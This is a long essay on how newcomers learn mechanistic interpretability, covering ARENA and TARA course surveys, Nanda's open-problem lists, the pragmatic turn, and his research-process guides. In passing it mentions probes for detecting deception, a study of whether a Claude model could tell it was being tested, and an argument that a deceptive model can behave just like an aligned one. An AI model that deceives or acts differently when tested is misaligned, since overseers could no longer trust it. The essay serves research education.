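| Participants | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Interpretability overall | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to about 6.3 |
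| Identifying circuits | 4.2 to 7.9 | 4.2 to 8.7 | 4.3 to 7.9 |
| Self-study to match the interpretability week | 3.5 weeks | 3.2 weeks | 2.4 weeks |

In ARENA 8.0, confidence in building a one-layer transformer from scratch also rose, from 6.6 to 9.2, and 16 of the 26 participants gave themselves 10 at the end.

Participants in all three courses finished more confident about identifying circuits than about interpretability as a whole. This is consistent with exercises teaching particular tasks better than they prepare people for the field. But the wording of the general scale may account for much of the gap, since a 10 meant "complete expert" and few people would call themselves that after a week.

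The differences between courses are hard to interpret. The sixth and seventh had nearly the same curriculum, but overall confidence in interpretability rose by 2.4 points in one and 3.3 in the other, so a difference of nearly a point can come from who attends or how they use the scale. The smaller rise in ARENA 8.0 is therefore weak evidence about whether its new material was better or worse.

The self-study estimate may have fallen from 3.5 weeks to 2.4 because participants covered less. Some said that they and others had got through only about half of the interpretability material, which would take less time to study alone. Another possible explanation is that language models made self-study easier, but then the estimates for the other subjects should have fallen too. Between ARENA 7.0 and 8.0, the estimate for reinforcement learning rose from 3.0 weeks to 3.3, and the estimate for the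 basics rose from 1.6 to 2.6.

Interpretability was still the most popular week, with nine of the 26 choosing it as their favourite. Several people found its pace harder than in the rest of the course. Those who wanted a longer course mostly wanted time to review and organise what they had learned, or to catch up.

One participant said the main benefit of the course was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than learning much faster than they could have alone. The organisers recognised this as an important part of what they offer. If this is true of many participants, the written exercises already contain most of what they need to know, and the course mainly gets them to finish.

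The format works less well for the evaluations week. Participants thought they could have learned as much in only 1.3 weeks of study, and often found that the exercises gave less immediate feedback on whether they were on the right track. Some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. These questions require judgement, so they are much harder to test automatically than a formula for attention scores.

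### The same exercises without the London course

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) taught from ARENA's material part-time. Its first course ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met every Saturday for 14 weeks, from 9:30 to 5, and worked in pairs with help from one remote teaching assistant. They covered roughly one ARENA day per week, spent five weeks on transformers and interpretability, skipped reinforcement learning and ended with a three-week project. Outside the Saturdays, they studied for about three and a half hours a week, not counting the project phase.

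TARA accepted 21 of 46 applicants, and 19 finished. These 19 put their chance of completing the ARENA curriculum alone at 42% on average, and nine of them put it at 30% or lower. These figures support the participant who valued structure, but they don't isolate the effect of structure, because the estimates come only from people who finished and TARA refunded a deposit of 150 Australian dollars to those who completed the course. The organisers spent about 900 Australian dollars per participant, using free venues and relying on volunteers for much of the work.

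TARA asked participants each week whether they could explain the main ideas to a newcomer, and most were moderately to very confident that they could. The hardest exercises for them were those on a network that plays the board game Othello. ARENA asked different questions, so the answers can't be used to compare how much people learned from TARA's Saturdays and ARENA's intensive weeks.

Other organisers have tried different formats. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes a remote course in which about half of the participants studied part-time, each using ARENA material chosen to suit them. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, offers expert-led group discussions. ARENA itself publishes extra resources for people who could not get a place in London.

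Kaieda's account shows what can go wrong without any of this. Most of the difficulties came from keeping track of the shapes of multi-dimensional arrays, not from the mathematics. Two packages needed for the SAE exercises had also failed to install, and the hints did not always explain why a piece of code was correct. Kaieda turned to a language model for help with these problems, any of which a teaching assistant could probably have solved in minutes. None of them involved choosing a question or deciding whether to believe a result, because the exercises had mostly settled both.

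### How much the ratings prove

ARENA's results show that participants felt more capable on the last day than at the start, but not how much better they became at research. The participants had already passed a coding test and an interview, and ARENA has published no comparison with similar people who did not attend. A person's confidence on the last day is also weak evidence of what they will be able to do a year later.

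Self-ratings could understate or overstate what participants gained. Some ARENA 6.0 participants said the course had shown them gaps they had not known about, so their first ratings were too high and the measured gain is too small. In ARENA 8.0, most participants thought their first ratings had been about right, but a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, which would make the measured gain too large.

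Job placements are not much better evidence so far. Six ARENA 8.0 participants had full-time AI safety positions lined up at the end of the course, but all six had received their offers before it began. Another two were in hiring processes that had started because of their time at ARENA.

O'Rourke and McDougall saw this problem in 2023. They planned to measure performance on open-ended exercises and to judge final projects on depth of understanding, originality, collaboration, clarity and engineering. ARENA's results from 2025 and 2026 still come mainly from surveys. ARENA has hundreds of applicants for each course, so it could also compare the later work of people it accepted with that of people who narrowly missed a place.

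A much larger study of short courses in another field gives reason for caution. In *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*, Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017) followed 294 students starting doctorates in the life sciences at 53 American institutions. Of these, 48 had attended a boot camp of two days to two weeks or a "bridge programme" of four to eight weeks. The students submitted research proposals or reports before their doctorates began and again after one and two years. Two experts scored each one without knowing who had written it. Feldon and colleagues also counted publications and surveyed the students about their confidence and sense of belonging.

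They made 115 comparisons between attendees and the rest, and found no benefit in any of them. Before they corrected for the number of comparisons, two results were statistically significant, or four when they adjusted for more of the students' background. All favoured the students who had *not* attended. Chance alone would produce about six significant results in 115 independent comparisons, so these results mean little.

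Feldon and colleagues gave two explanations that could apply to ARENA. People generally learn more when they spread the same hours over a longer period, but they tend to mistake a course's intensity for its effectiveness. There is also evidence that graduate students do not improve much at designing experiments or analysing data until they can use the literature and form a testable hypothesis. If so, a short course may teach experimental design and data analysis too early.

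Word (2017), in *When Do Workshops Work?*, disputed how far the result generalises. Word's organisation, the Carpentries, runs short coding workshops, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objections are good. The 48 attendees had gone to an unknown number of programmes with different aims, and pooling them could hide a benefit from the writing courses if others had studied statistics. Students who didn't attend also learn much of the same content later in their doctorates, so they could catch up. Word accepted that a longer course is better when one is available. The Carpentries' evidence of success is a survey in which 530 people rated themselves, the kind of evidence that Feldon and colleagues distrusted.

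A simple comparison of 48 people with 246 would miss a real benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations roughly half the time, and more often after correcting for many comparisons. So the study makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

The catching-up objection is especially relevant to ARENA. Participants in the 2023 course said that their undergraduate degrees had not covered the transformer, and few of them would have gone on to a doctorate that taught circuit analysis. ARENA also teaches a narrower set of skills than most of those programmes, over several weeks, with constant practice. Most importantly, Feldon and colleagues scored ten research skills in the students' writing, and programming was not among them, so their result does not contradict the claim that people leave ARENA able to build a transformer or write a patching experiment. A capable programmer who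 has done both in the past month can probably do them again.

The comparison is closer for research judgement. The ten skills included framing hypotheses, designing experiments, drawing conclusions from data and recognising limitations. Interpretability researchers need all of these, but ARENA's exercises mostly do this work for participants. The study gives no reason to expect that a one-week final project would teach these skills, and a participant's enthusiasm on the last day would not show that it had.

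### New material and upkeep

Before ARENA 8.0, McDougall added three interpretability sets and five sets on alignment science, each with a day or two of work:

- **Linear probes.** Students replicate *The Geometry of Truth*, which found that true and false statements separate cleanly in a model's activations, and a study that used probes to detect deception.
- **Activation oracles.** An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Students assemble one from a base model and a small add-on, and use oracles to compare versions of a model.
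- **Attribution graphs.** Students write the code that calculates the links between features and prunes the weak ones. Only then do they use a library that does it for them.

McDougall also split the old SAE set in two because it had grown too long. One of the alignment science sets replicates Thought Anchors, a paper about the sentences in a model's reasoning.

Every addition makes the timetable harder to keep. The interpretability chapter now has twelve sets, but the London course spends five days on the subject, and in ARENA 8.0 some participants got through about half of what the organisers had intended. The announced topics for ARENA 9.0 include steering vectors and linear probes but not SAEs, activation oracles or attribution graphs. The list may not be complete, though dropping topics would be a sensible way to save time. Independent learners can skip sets.

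Old material also needs constant repair because libraries change and AI companies withdraw models that the exercises use. McDougall lists tested, working notebooks first among ARENA's advantages over giving a paper to an AI coding tool. He used to tell students to complete the exercises without AI help, but now leans towards letting them use it to move faster. The course's descriptions also fall behind, and the ARENA 9.0 call still mentions "using GPT-3 and 4 to streamline your learning".

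Much of this work has depended on one person. When McDougall announced the new sets, he did not plan to write more in the short to medium term and asked for volunteers to cover model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular flaw. ARENA hoped to hire a full-time content developer in 2026. Its organisers say that techniques can become obsolete within months. Somebody therefore has to decide each year whether topics such as attribution graphs are still worth teaching. One ARENA 8.0 participant asked whether the course should spend less time on mechanistic interpretability because employers' priorities were shifting.

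## Lists of open problems

The patching guides and ARENA's exercises start from questions that someone else has chosen. To do research, a newcomer then needs a new question, and recognising a good one takes experience they don't yet have. A list of open problems supplies the question, so newcomers can start research before they have learned to choose questions themselves.

### Nanda's 200 problems

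Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is a series of posts begun in December 2022. After an introduction, nine posts each cover one research area, explaining why it matters, giving tips, recommending reading and software, and listing problems. Because the series was for newcomers, Nanda focused on concrete problems where he expected them to make progress and left out important directions that were less concrete.

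The list is longer than its title suggests. Readers built two public trackers for it, and the one on the website Coda, *Card View for COP*, divides it into 339 entries.

| Area | Entries | One of its questions |
|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | What can a three-layer model do that a two-layer model can't? |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | How does a model form three-letter acronyms? |
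| Algorithmic problems | 33 | How does a small transformer sort a list? |
| Neurons and directions with several jobs | 45 | How does a model tell apart the different things one neuron responds to? |
| Training | 38 | Why does a model learn five-digit addition in separate jumps, one per digit? |
| Techniques and tools | 59 | When does activation patching break? |
| Image models | 18 | Do image generators have neurons for artistic styles? |
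| Reinforcement learning | 22 | How does a small network play Pong? |
| Features of language models | 63 | Which neurons separate the two meanings of "bat"? |

Nanda gave each problem a difficulty rating, and warned that the ratings, especially the times, were rough guesses:

- **A:** a good first problem, which might take a few days to two weeks after some preparation
- **B:** approachable for beginners, but likely to take several weeks or more
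- **C:** harder or vaguer, and possibly enough for an internship of two or three months
- **D:** ambitious, but only a rough idea that the researcher has to turn into a project

The Coda tracker's main table lists 64 entries with a difficulty rating of A, 169 with B, 91 with C and 15 with D. The A and B entries, about 69% of the total, should suit beginners. The true share is probably a little lower, because where Nanda gave a range, the table usually shows only the easier rating.

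In the introduction to his list, Nanda warned readers against thinking they must master many skills before they try any research. He also warned against expecting research to be easy and then deciding they aren't suited to it when they get stuck. He advised them to pick a problem that excites them and to be happy if they learn a lot, even if the project fails. He wrote that good research is a difficult skill, especially hard to learn without mentorship. As he could mentor only a few people himself, he suggested contacting junior researchers such as doctoral students.

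### What one entry leaves open

Problem 2.4, rated B, is to work out how a model produces three-letter acronyms. Its one example is "The Acrobatic Circus Group (ACG) and the Ringmaster Friendship Union (", which the model should continue with "RFU". The reader still has to choose a model, write more prompts, decide how to corrupt them, pick a measure and decide when the explanation is complete. The post's general tips help with some of this.

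García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) answered the question for GPT-2 small in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, and their paper shows how much work those decisions involve. To reduce noise, they wanted every prompt to split into tokens in the same way, so they required each word to be two tokens, the first being just its capital letter, and each acronym to be three single-letter tokens. Only 381 of 6,775 common nouns and 2,740 of the 17,576 possible acronyms qualified. The resulting 800 prompts are odd phrases such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which helps because the model can't have memorised "WVZ" as it may have memorised "CPU". The prompts also omit the finished acronym that comes first in Nanda's example, so the task differs slightly from the one on the list.

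García-Carrasco and colleagues measured the logit difference between the right letter and the highest-scoring wrong capital letter. The average was 2.22, so the right letter was typically about nine times as likely as that wrong one.

They then corrupted the prompts in three ways. In "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", where the next letter should be L, they replaced "Lender", "Cane Knee" or "CK". Replacing "Lender" revealed four heads that attend to the capital letter of the next word and copy it. Replacing "CK" showed that the model uses the letters already in the acronym to find its place in the phrase. Replacing "Cane Knee" had a weaker effect, spread over many heads, because the model can get the same information more easily from "CK". Finally, they replaced the output of every head outside their proposed circuit with its average over all the prompts. With only the circuit's eight heads intact,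 out of 144, the model performed slightly better than before.

Most of these steps follow the patching guides. The guides leave the choice of corruptions to the researcher. Here, that choice came from thinking about where in the prompt the model might get the information it needs.

The entry also gives no reason to study acronyms. García-Carrasco and colleagues studied them because earlier work had explained only single-token predictions, while an acronym requires predicting three tokens in a row. A reader who takes the problem from the list misses this argument, which is a large part of what made the problem worth a paper.

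### How many problems people took up

Jay Bailey, a reader of the series, made the other tracker, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*. It has one column for existing work and another where people can sign up for a problem. In September 2025, 18 of its first 98 problems had existing work listed. Several of the 18 are far from solved. One row links to a student project that offers "a partial solution", and another to a paper that "may tackle" its problem.

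The listed work is concentrated on the easiest problems. Seven of the 13 problems rated a plain A have work listed, compared with 11 of the other 85. By area, 10 of the 33 algorithmic problems have work listed, but none of the 23 on toy language models do. Nanda described algorithmic problems as easier because they have a clear right answer, but also as less useful. So newcomers seem to have preferred questions where they could tell whether they had succeeded, though the numbers are small and depend on who reported their work.

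Another nine of the 98 problems list a name but no work, and at least six of these claims were over a year old. Some of these people may have finished without updating the spreadsheet, so the missing entries don't prove that they gave up.

*By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), a market on the prediction site Manifold, let traders bet on how much of the list people would complete. The two trackers together showed work on 29 problems by January 2025, up from 12 in July 2023. The market settled at 14%, based on 29 problems out of 200. Dividing by the 339 entries instead gives less than 9%.

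Both trackers leave out a lot of work. In May 2026 the Coda tracker listed work on only 13 entries, and its newest dated claim was from April 2024. Of the 98 problems above, it lists work on 9, while the spreadsheet lists work on 18. Neither tracker mentions the acronym paper, although someone had signed up for that problem on the spreadsheet in July 2023.

The Coda tracker also lists no work on Problems 6.14 and 6.15, though Nanda himself co-wrote a paper that answers both, Zhang and Nanda's 2023 comparison of patching methods. Problem 6.14 is whether patching with noise gives the same results as ordinary activation patching. The Mary and John task and factual recall are its suggested test cases, and the paper uses both. Problem 6.15 is what changes if researchers patch single layers instead of ten neighbouring ones.

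That comparison is probably the best example of a paper that grew out of the list, since one of its two authors had written the questions. The connection is harder to establish for other papers, because a link in a tracker shows only that a paper is relevant to a problem. The clearest case involving a reader is Problem 4.4, which is about how a small model stores features when some are much rarer than others. Someone signed up for it in September 2024, and the same row links to a post on exactly this question.

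A bachelor's thesis, a BlueDot course project and a university assignment appear in other rows. If people used the list mainly to practise, a count of solved problems understates its value, but nobody has measured how much they learned.

### Apollo's project ideas and the 2025 review

In mid-2024 the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a list of project ideas that it didn't have time to pursue. The team wrote that earlier lists such as Nanda's had been very useful to people entering the field. But Nanda's was by then more than a year and a half old, and many of its ideas no longer matched what some researchers considered the frontier.

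The largest change was in subject. Nanda's list doesn't discuss SAEs, while Apollo's opens with a long section on SAEs and transcoders, written for readers who already know what they are. One idea, which is close to a ready-made experiment, is to check whether SAEs trained on language models learn pairs of units that point in opposite directions. An SAE unit's activation can't be negative, so if a model uses the two ends of one direction for opposite meanings, such as hot and cold, the SAE needs two units to represent them. The team had already seen such pairs in artificial data.

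Other ideas are much larger. One is to write Python code for every simple rule that researchers can find in a tiny language model, then compare how well the code and the model predict text.

Each of Apollo's ideas is listed with the first name of the person who proposed it rather than a difficulty rating, and the team invited readers to get in touch. It also warned that some ideas were vague and that not every member considered every idea a high priority. A name may be more useful to a newcomer than a rating, because the person who proposed an idea can explain what it meant and whether it is still worth doing.

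In their 2025 review of open problems, Sharkey and colleagues ask what the field as a whole should prioritise. They group the problems into improving the methods, applying them to particular goals, and dealing with the social and political questions that the work raises. About thirty researchers from 18 organisations contributed, including Nanda and several members of the Apollo team. Apollo combined their views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and the contributors warn that individual authors may not agree with all of the review.

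The review helps a researcher or funder choose a direction for several years, but it is much less useful to someone choosing a project for next month. One of the central problems it lists is how to divide a network into parts that make sense. A newcomer would first have to find a small question within that problem, such as Apollo's question about opposite directions. Nanda's easier entries are meant to spare newcomers this step.

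### How the lists aged

Parts of Nanda's list became outdated for practical reasons. Many entries on features rely on Neuroscope, a website he had built that shows which texts most activate each neuron. Within months, OpenAI had published a better tool and Nanda was recommending it instead. Three entries depend on a model that the research group CarperAI had not yet released.

In July 2024 Nanda added a note to the introduction calling the series "fairly out of date" and saying he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. As an example, he noted that it left out SAEs, which he considered one of the more interesting areas at the time. The spreadsheet has no such warning, and at least five people have signed up for problems there since the note, most recently in May 2025. A newcomer who starts from the spreadsheet can easily spend weeks on a problem that Nanda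 no longer recommends.

By the end of 2025, many of the questions on Apollo's list were still open, but some leading researchers had changed their minds about what interpretability was for.

### The pragmatic turn

In his introduction to an interview with Nanda on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda now considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" and saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

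Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out its alternative in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* at the end of 2025. Over the previous year, the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It now looks for problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal.

Google DeepMind also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, probing and steering, and designing something new only after these have failed. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites an Anthropic study of whether a Claude Sonnet model could tell that it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

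By this standard, most of Nanda's original problems are no longer worth solving for their own sake. Knowing how GPT-2 forms acronyms, for example, doesn't help make current models safer. Many of Apollo's ideas for improving SAEs would also have to wait until a simpler method had failed on some task.

There is a good case for the ambitious approach. Nanda himself made part of it in 2022, when he argued that a sufficiently capable aligned model and one that deceives its users could behave identically. A proxy task that measures only behaviour might miss this difference. Research driven by curiosity has also proved useful before. Researchers found induction heads by taking apart two-layer models of no practical use, then found the same heads in every language model they examined. That project would have been hard to justify in advance by its effect on safety.

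*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds an argument about incentives. The pragmatic approach compares resource-intensive interpretability methods with methods that need fewer resources and never look inside the model. The work that scores well in this comparison will survive, but it may not be the work that produces understanding. The post urges researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving the metric.

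Induction heads are one success of curiosity-driven research, but nobody knows how many such projects led nowhere. Google DeepMind's team also leaves more room for exploration than its critics suggest. It accepts that curiosity-driven work can be very effective, but advises researchers to start in a setting that is likely to be useful, set a time limit, and then check their findings on a proxy task. Its advice is for researchers who share its goals, and it asks for more pragmatic work at the margin. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long researchers should explore before they need a measurable result, and whether proxy tasks can detect real understanding.

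Apart from this dispute, the pragmatic approach helps beginners because a proxy task with a simple baseline lets them see whether their method achieved anything, whereas an interesting plot of GPT-2's attention heads proves very little. But somebody has to choose a good proxy task, which is at least as hard as choosing a problem.

The newer lists give beginners less help with choosing a project than Nanda's did. Google DeepMind published a companion post of research directions relevant to the safety of advanced AI. Martian, an AI company, is offering a $1 million prize for work that addresses four criticisms of the field: its explanations often rest on correlation, are of little use to engineers, cover only narrow cases and don't scale to the largest models. The company suggests working on models that write code, because code is easy to test. These criticisms are useful for judging a finished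 project, but entrants still have to decide what to work on.

### What readers learn about choosing a problem

Nanda put some of his research taste into the series by marking the problems that excited him most and explaining in each post why he cared about the area. A reader who studies both together can begin to see how he judged problems. Neither tracker has a column for the marks or the explanations, so people who browse the trackers miss the part of the series most relevant to choosing a problem.

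The entries also contain patterns that a reader can reuse. Several involve testing whether a result from one model holds in another. Others involve finding a case where a standard technique breaks, or comparing a model before and after further training. Six entries invite the reader to "choose your own adventure". The one on toy language models explains how to find a question by running the models on text with interesting patterns, looking for tokens that they predict unusually well, and trying to work out how they do it. The Coda tracker lists no work on any of the six, although people who found their own question had little reason to report it there.

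Even with these entries, a reader could follow the method, find ten behaviours that a model handles well, and not know which one deserves a month of work. García-Carrasco and colleagues could say why acronyms were worth explaining because they knew what earlier papers had and hadn't done. That knowledge goes out of date, so a list needs an author who keeps revising it or a mentor who can say when a problem is no longer interesting.

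A list of open problems lets most readers postpone choosing their own research question. This order makes sense because a beginner who has never finished a project can't judge whether a question is answerable in three weeks, and finishing an A-rated problem is a way to find out that takes little effort. But a second problem from the same list gives them more practice at answering questions and hardly any at choosing them. Nanda's later guides to the research process teach this skill more directly, through exercises in generating and rating ideas.

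## Neel Nanda's guides to the research process

A newcomer who takes a question from a list still has to decide which experiment to run first, when to believe a result and when to give up. Nanda wrote about these decisions in 2025, after supervising more than twenty papers. His *How I Think About My Research Process* opens a sequence of four posts on the phases of a project, useful habits of mind, research taste and writing papers. He drafted the first post with a language model, giving it a long voice memo and about 200,000 tokens of his earlier writing. In September 2025 he published a longer guide for newcomers that draws on all four posts and adds a timetable.

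### A month of basics, then research

The September guide has three stages:

- **Basics (at most a month).** The reader codes a transformer from scratch, learns to use an interpretability library and studies four techniques. These are activation patching, linear probes, using existing SAEs, and finding the texts that most strongly activate part of a model.
- **Small projects (one to five days each, for two to four weeks).** The reader practises running and interpreting experiments, and expects to throw the projects away.
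- **Full projects (in sprints of one to two weeks).** After each sprint the reader reviews it and moves to something else unless it is going very well. The reader also starts to practise choosing problems and writing up results.

Nanda defines a month as about 200 working hours. He limits the time spent on the basics because newcomers never feel they have finished learning them, and academics in particular tend to read papers for months before they write any code. His test for each technique is whether the reader can explain its core to a friend and code it on GPT-2 small, looking things up where necessary. He recommends only four of ARENA's exercise sets, two of them only in part.

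One exercise combines several of the basic skills. The reader has a language model generate 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through GPT-2 small, and subtracts the average activation on the sad prompts from the average on the happy ones to get a steering vector. The reader adds this vector to the residual stream while GPT-2 generates text, then has a language model rate how happy the text sounds.

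Nanda also warns readers to leave the first token of a prompt out of the averages, because its activations are abnormal, and to try many strengths for the vector, because the effect depends heavily on this setting. Both details, like the short thread in the Moscow laboratory, can be explained in a sentence.

### Four phases of a project

Nanda divides a project into four phases with different aims:

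1. **Ideation:** choose a problem, such as what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat.
2. **Exploration:** gain as much information as possible, usually without a hypothesis.
3. **Understanding:** find out whether a particular hypothesis is true. In the chat example, it might be that the model stores a summary of the user's message at the marker that ends the user's turn.
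4. **Distillation:** reduce the findings to between one and three claims, collect enough evidence to convince a skeptical outsider, and write them up.

Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they are exploring but believe they should already be testing a hypothesis. They have no obvious next step and take this as a sign of failure. In his experience, a researcher often spends more than half of a project working out what is happening and what the plan should be.

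The phases also need different standards of evidence. In *My Research Process*, the post on habits of mind, Nanda accepts a close study of a single prompt during exploration, because a researcher who keeps collecting varied information will soon notice a mistake. To test a hypothesis, he wants numbers, or at least examples chosen at random. He makes an exception for claims that something exists, because one example can prove them.

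Researchers often go back a phase. Many notice a missing experiment only when they write up the project, so Nanda usually tells the people he supervises to start writing a month before a conference deadline.

### Which skills to learn first

A research project needs many skills at once, and Nanda advises newcomers to learn those with the fastest feedback first. His ordering also separates the basic form of a skill from its harder parts.

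| Time until feedback | Skills | Harder parts, with slower feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Planning and writing experiment code; running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result | Designing great experiments; knowing when rough code is good enough; spotting subtle bugs; judging whether results support a conclusion; spotting interpretability illusions |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results | Noticing one's own subtle confusions; knowing the literature deeply; making the work clear and interesting to others |
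| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding whether to continue or change direction; rejecting bad ideas without trying them | – |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas | – |

Choosing projects is a slower skill to learn than writing experiments, because someone can write ten small experiments in a day and learn from the mistakes in each, but has to wait three months to learn from the choice of a three-month project. Nanda therefore tells beginners to "cheat" on the slow skills by extending a published paper or borrowing a mentor's idea.

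Interpretability illusions are hard to place in this ordering. Nanda defines a feedback loop as the process from having an idea for an experiment to getting its results, which may take minutes for a patching experiment. But the results may not show that the researcher's conclusion is wrong. The directions that Makelov and colleagues studied changed the model's answer as a researcher would have hoped, and repeating the same patch would have given the same impression. To learn from this mistake, a researcher needs another kind of check or a person who doubts the result. Fast experiments therefore give beginners more practice at running patches than at interpreting them.

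### Turning judgement into rules

Nanda reports that telling people to try harder to be skeptical doesn't work very well, because too little skepticism just feels like doing research. He found something similar with priorities. People can often think of a better use of their time if someone asks, but normally nothing prompts them to. Many of his rules are prompts of this kind:

- After two hours of exploration without learning anything, try another approach.
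- After two or three failed approaches to a small project, feel free to choose another problem.
- After two days without learning anything in a full project, seriously consider a new one.
- Before any experiment that takes more than 30 minutes, stop and look for a faster way to get the information.
- Before testing a hypothesis, spend five minutes listing ways it could be false.
- After a small project, spend at least an hour reviewing what worked, what didn't and what to do differently.

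For full projects, he extends the two-hour limit to five hours. He gives no evidence for these particular numbers, and they probably matter less than having some limit.

Nanda also wants researchers to compare a method with the best simple alternative, and to put equal effort into tuning both. Someone who presents a useful steering vector, for example, should show that it works better than changing the model's instructions. If a method has several parts, the researcher should remove each in turn to see whether the method still works. He cites a technique for making models forget dangerous knowledge. Its inventors attributed its success to a meaningful steering vector, but later work found that a random vector did just as well.

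He also asks researchers to include randomly selected examples in write-ups, so that readers don't see only the most convincing ones, and to track which claims they made before seeing the results.

Nanda also advises researchers to distrust exciting results, and justifies this with Bayesian reasoning. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a beginner gets 100 results and half of them are true. Most true results are dull, so perhaps 5 of the 50 true results are exciting. Bugs and illusions can produce almost anything, so perhaps 15 of the 50 false results are exciting. Then only 5 of the 20 exciting results are true, which is 25%, compared with 50% of all results.

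### The rules applied to one small project

Nanda suggests, as one starter project, replicating the truth probes from *The Geometry of Truth* on a newer model and finding where they fail. The following version of that project is invented, including the numbers.

On the first morning, a newcomer trains a linear probe on statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". The probe classifies 97% of new statements about cities correctly. The newcomer then plots its accuracy at every layer. After two hours, the plots all look alike and the newcomer has learned nothing from them, so they stop and read the statements the probe got wrong, most of which are about little-known cities. The newcomer hypothesizes that the probe detects whether the model considers a statement true, and that it fails where the model doesn't know the answer.

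Before testing this, they spend five minutes listing ways it could be false:

- Some countries may appear more often in the false statements, so the probe may be recognising countries.
- The probe may detect only that a city and a country often occur together in text.

To test the first possibility, the newcomer rebuilds the dataset so that each country appears equally often in true and false statements. Accuracy hardly changes. To test the second, they use negated statements such as "Paris is not in France", which is false although the two names go together. The probe's accuracy on these statements falls to 12%. Guessing would give 50%, and reversing the probe's answers would make 88% of them correct, so it is still picking up something reliable, but it cannot be detecting truth.

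As a baseline, the newcomer asks the model directly whether each statement is true, and the model answers 95% correctly with or without the "not". The probe is worse than asking. In their notes, the newcomer records the result alongside ten random negated statements. In the review, they realise that testing negation would have taken ten minutes on the first morning. They could now train a probe on both kinds of statement or move on, and either is fine because this was a throwaway project.

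The newcomer could learn from the rules when to stop and make a list, but not what to put on it. Someone who didn't think of negation could have followed every rule and still trusted the probe. Nanda acknowledges this gap, calling experiment design a deep skill and writing that he is "not sure how to teach it other than through experience".

Nanda suggests analysing why the experiments in admired papers were effective, imagining an obnoxious skeptic who rejects every argument, and looking for flaws in published papers, ideally by running the experiments. His own method is to imagine a world in which the hypothesis is true, work out what else would follow, and check whether any of it could be tested. Because any list of alternative explanations will be incomplete, he tells researchers to assume that the most likely one is something they haven't thought of. That is good advice, but it doesn't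 help them find the explanation. For that, he recommends asking another researcher, especially a mentor.

Applying the time limits also takes judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as learning. A person who makes a new plot every few minutes, as Nanda recommends, can easily think they are learning when they aren't.

Some readers need the opposite of Nanda's advice. He warns that some people spend too long on unpromising details, while others never start because they are waiting for the perfect project. He assumes that readers know which problem they have. Many probably do, but a supervisor who watches someone work for a few weeks doesn't have to rely on that person's self-assessment.

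### Research taste

Nanda defines research taste as the intuitions and judgement that guide open-ended decisions throughout a project. These decisions include choosing a problem, deciding whether an odd result is worth investigating, and choosing which finding to build a paper around. He uses this broad definition because he thinks getting better at one of these decisions often helps with the others.

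In the post on taste, also part of *My Research Process*, he divides it into four ingredients:

- **Intuition** is the immediate feeling that an idea is promising, or that an explanation is too simple.
- **A conceptual framework** is knowledge of how transformers work, what earlier research found and what each technique can show. It lets a researcher explain an intuition or overrule it.
- **A strategic picture** is an understanding of which problems matter, what people have already tried and what would count as a new contribution.
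- **Conviction** is enough belief in a direction to keep going after setbacks.

Nanda thinks the conceptual framework and the strategic picture are much easier to learn from papers and existing teaching material. By this account, much of research taste is already written down, and the rest is mostly intuition.

Conviction is useful but risky. A newcomer working alone may have no good reason for it, whereas the Glasgow physicists had seen good reason for theirs in Moscow. Nanda says people usually become confident in their ideas long before their intuitions are any good, and that seeing a few exciting ideas fail tends to help. The September guide lists only the first three ingredients and describes confidence mainly as a trap.

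Nanda explains why research taste takes so long to learn by comparing the process to training a neural network. A new researcher's intuition is like an untrained network, which makes poor predictions until it has seen many examples. Researchers get these examples slowly. Someone who completes a project every three months finds out only about four times a year whether they chose a good problem, and even then a project may have failed because of bad luck or poor execution rather than a bad choice of problem.

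The analogy suggests two ways to speed this up. One is to learn more from each example, by writing down a prediction beforehand and analysing afterwards why it was right or wrong. The other is to find more examples. A mentor's opinion of an idea is like a label in a training set, and a newcomer can get it within minutes. Papers also provide examples, but the sample is biased because researchers publish more successes than failures.

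### Exercises for developing taste

Nanda's exercises follow from this analogy, and he credits Chris Olah, a researcher who helped found the field, with inspiring them. Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) starts from the same problem, that testing an idea properly often takes months, and proposes ways to get much more feedback of lower quality. Nanda's versions are:

- **Compare ratings.** Write down at least 20 research ideas and rate each out of ten before seeing a mentor's ratings. Discuss the ideas where the two differ most.
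- **Predict the mentor's answers.** Before a meeting, write down the questions and what the mentor will probably say. If the mentor says something else, ask why.
- **Paraphrase.** Repeat the mentor's reasoning in different words and ask what is missing.
- **Predict a paper.** Read the introduction, stop, and guess the methods and main results before reading on.

Only the last of these is designed for someone working alone. It takes little effort, and a reader can repeat it with hundreds of papers. But most published ideas reportedly worked, so a reader who always predicts success will usually be right. The exercise can therefore teach much more about which methods suit a question than about which questions to avoid.

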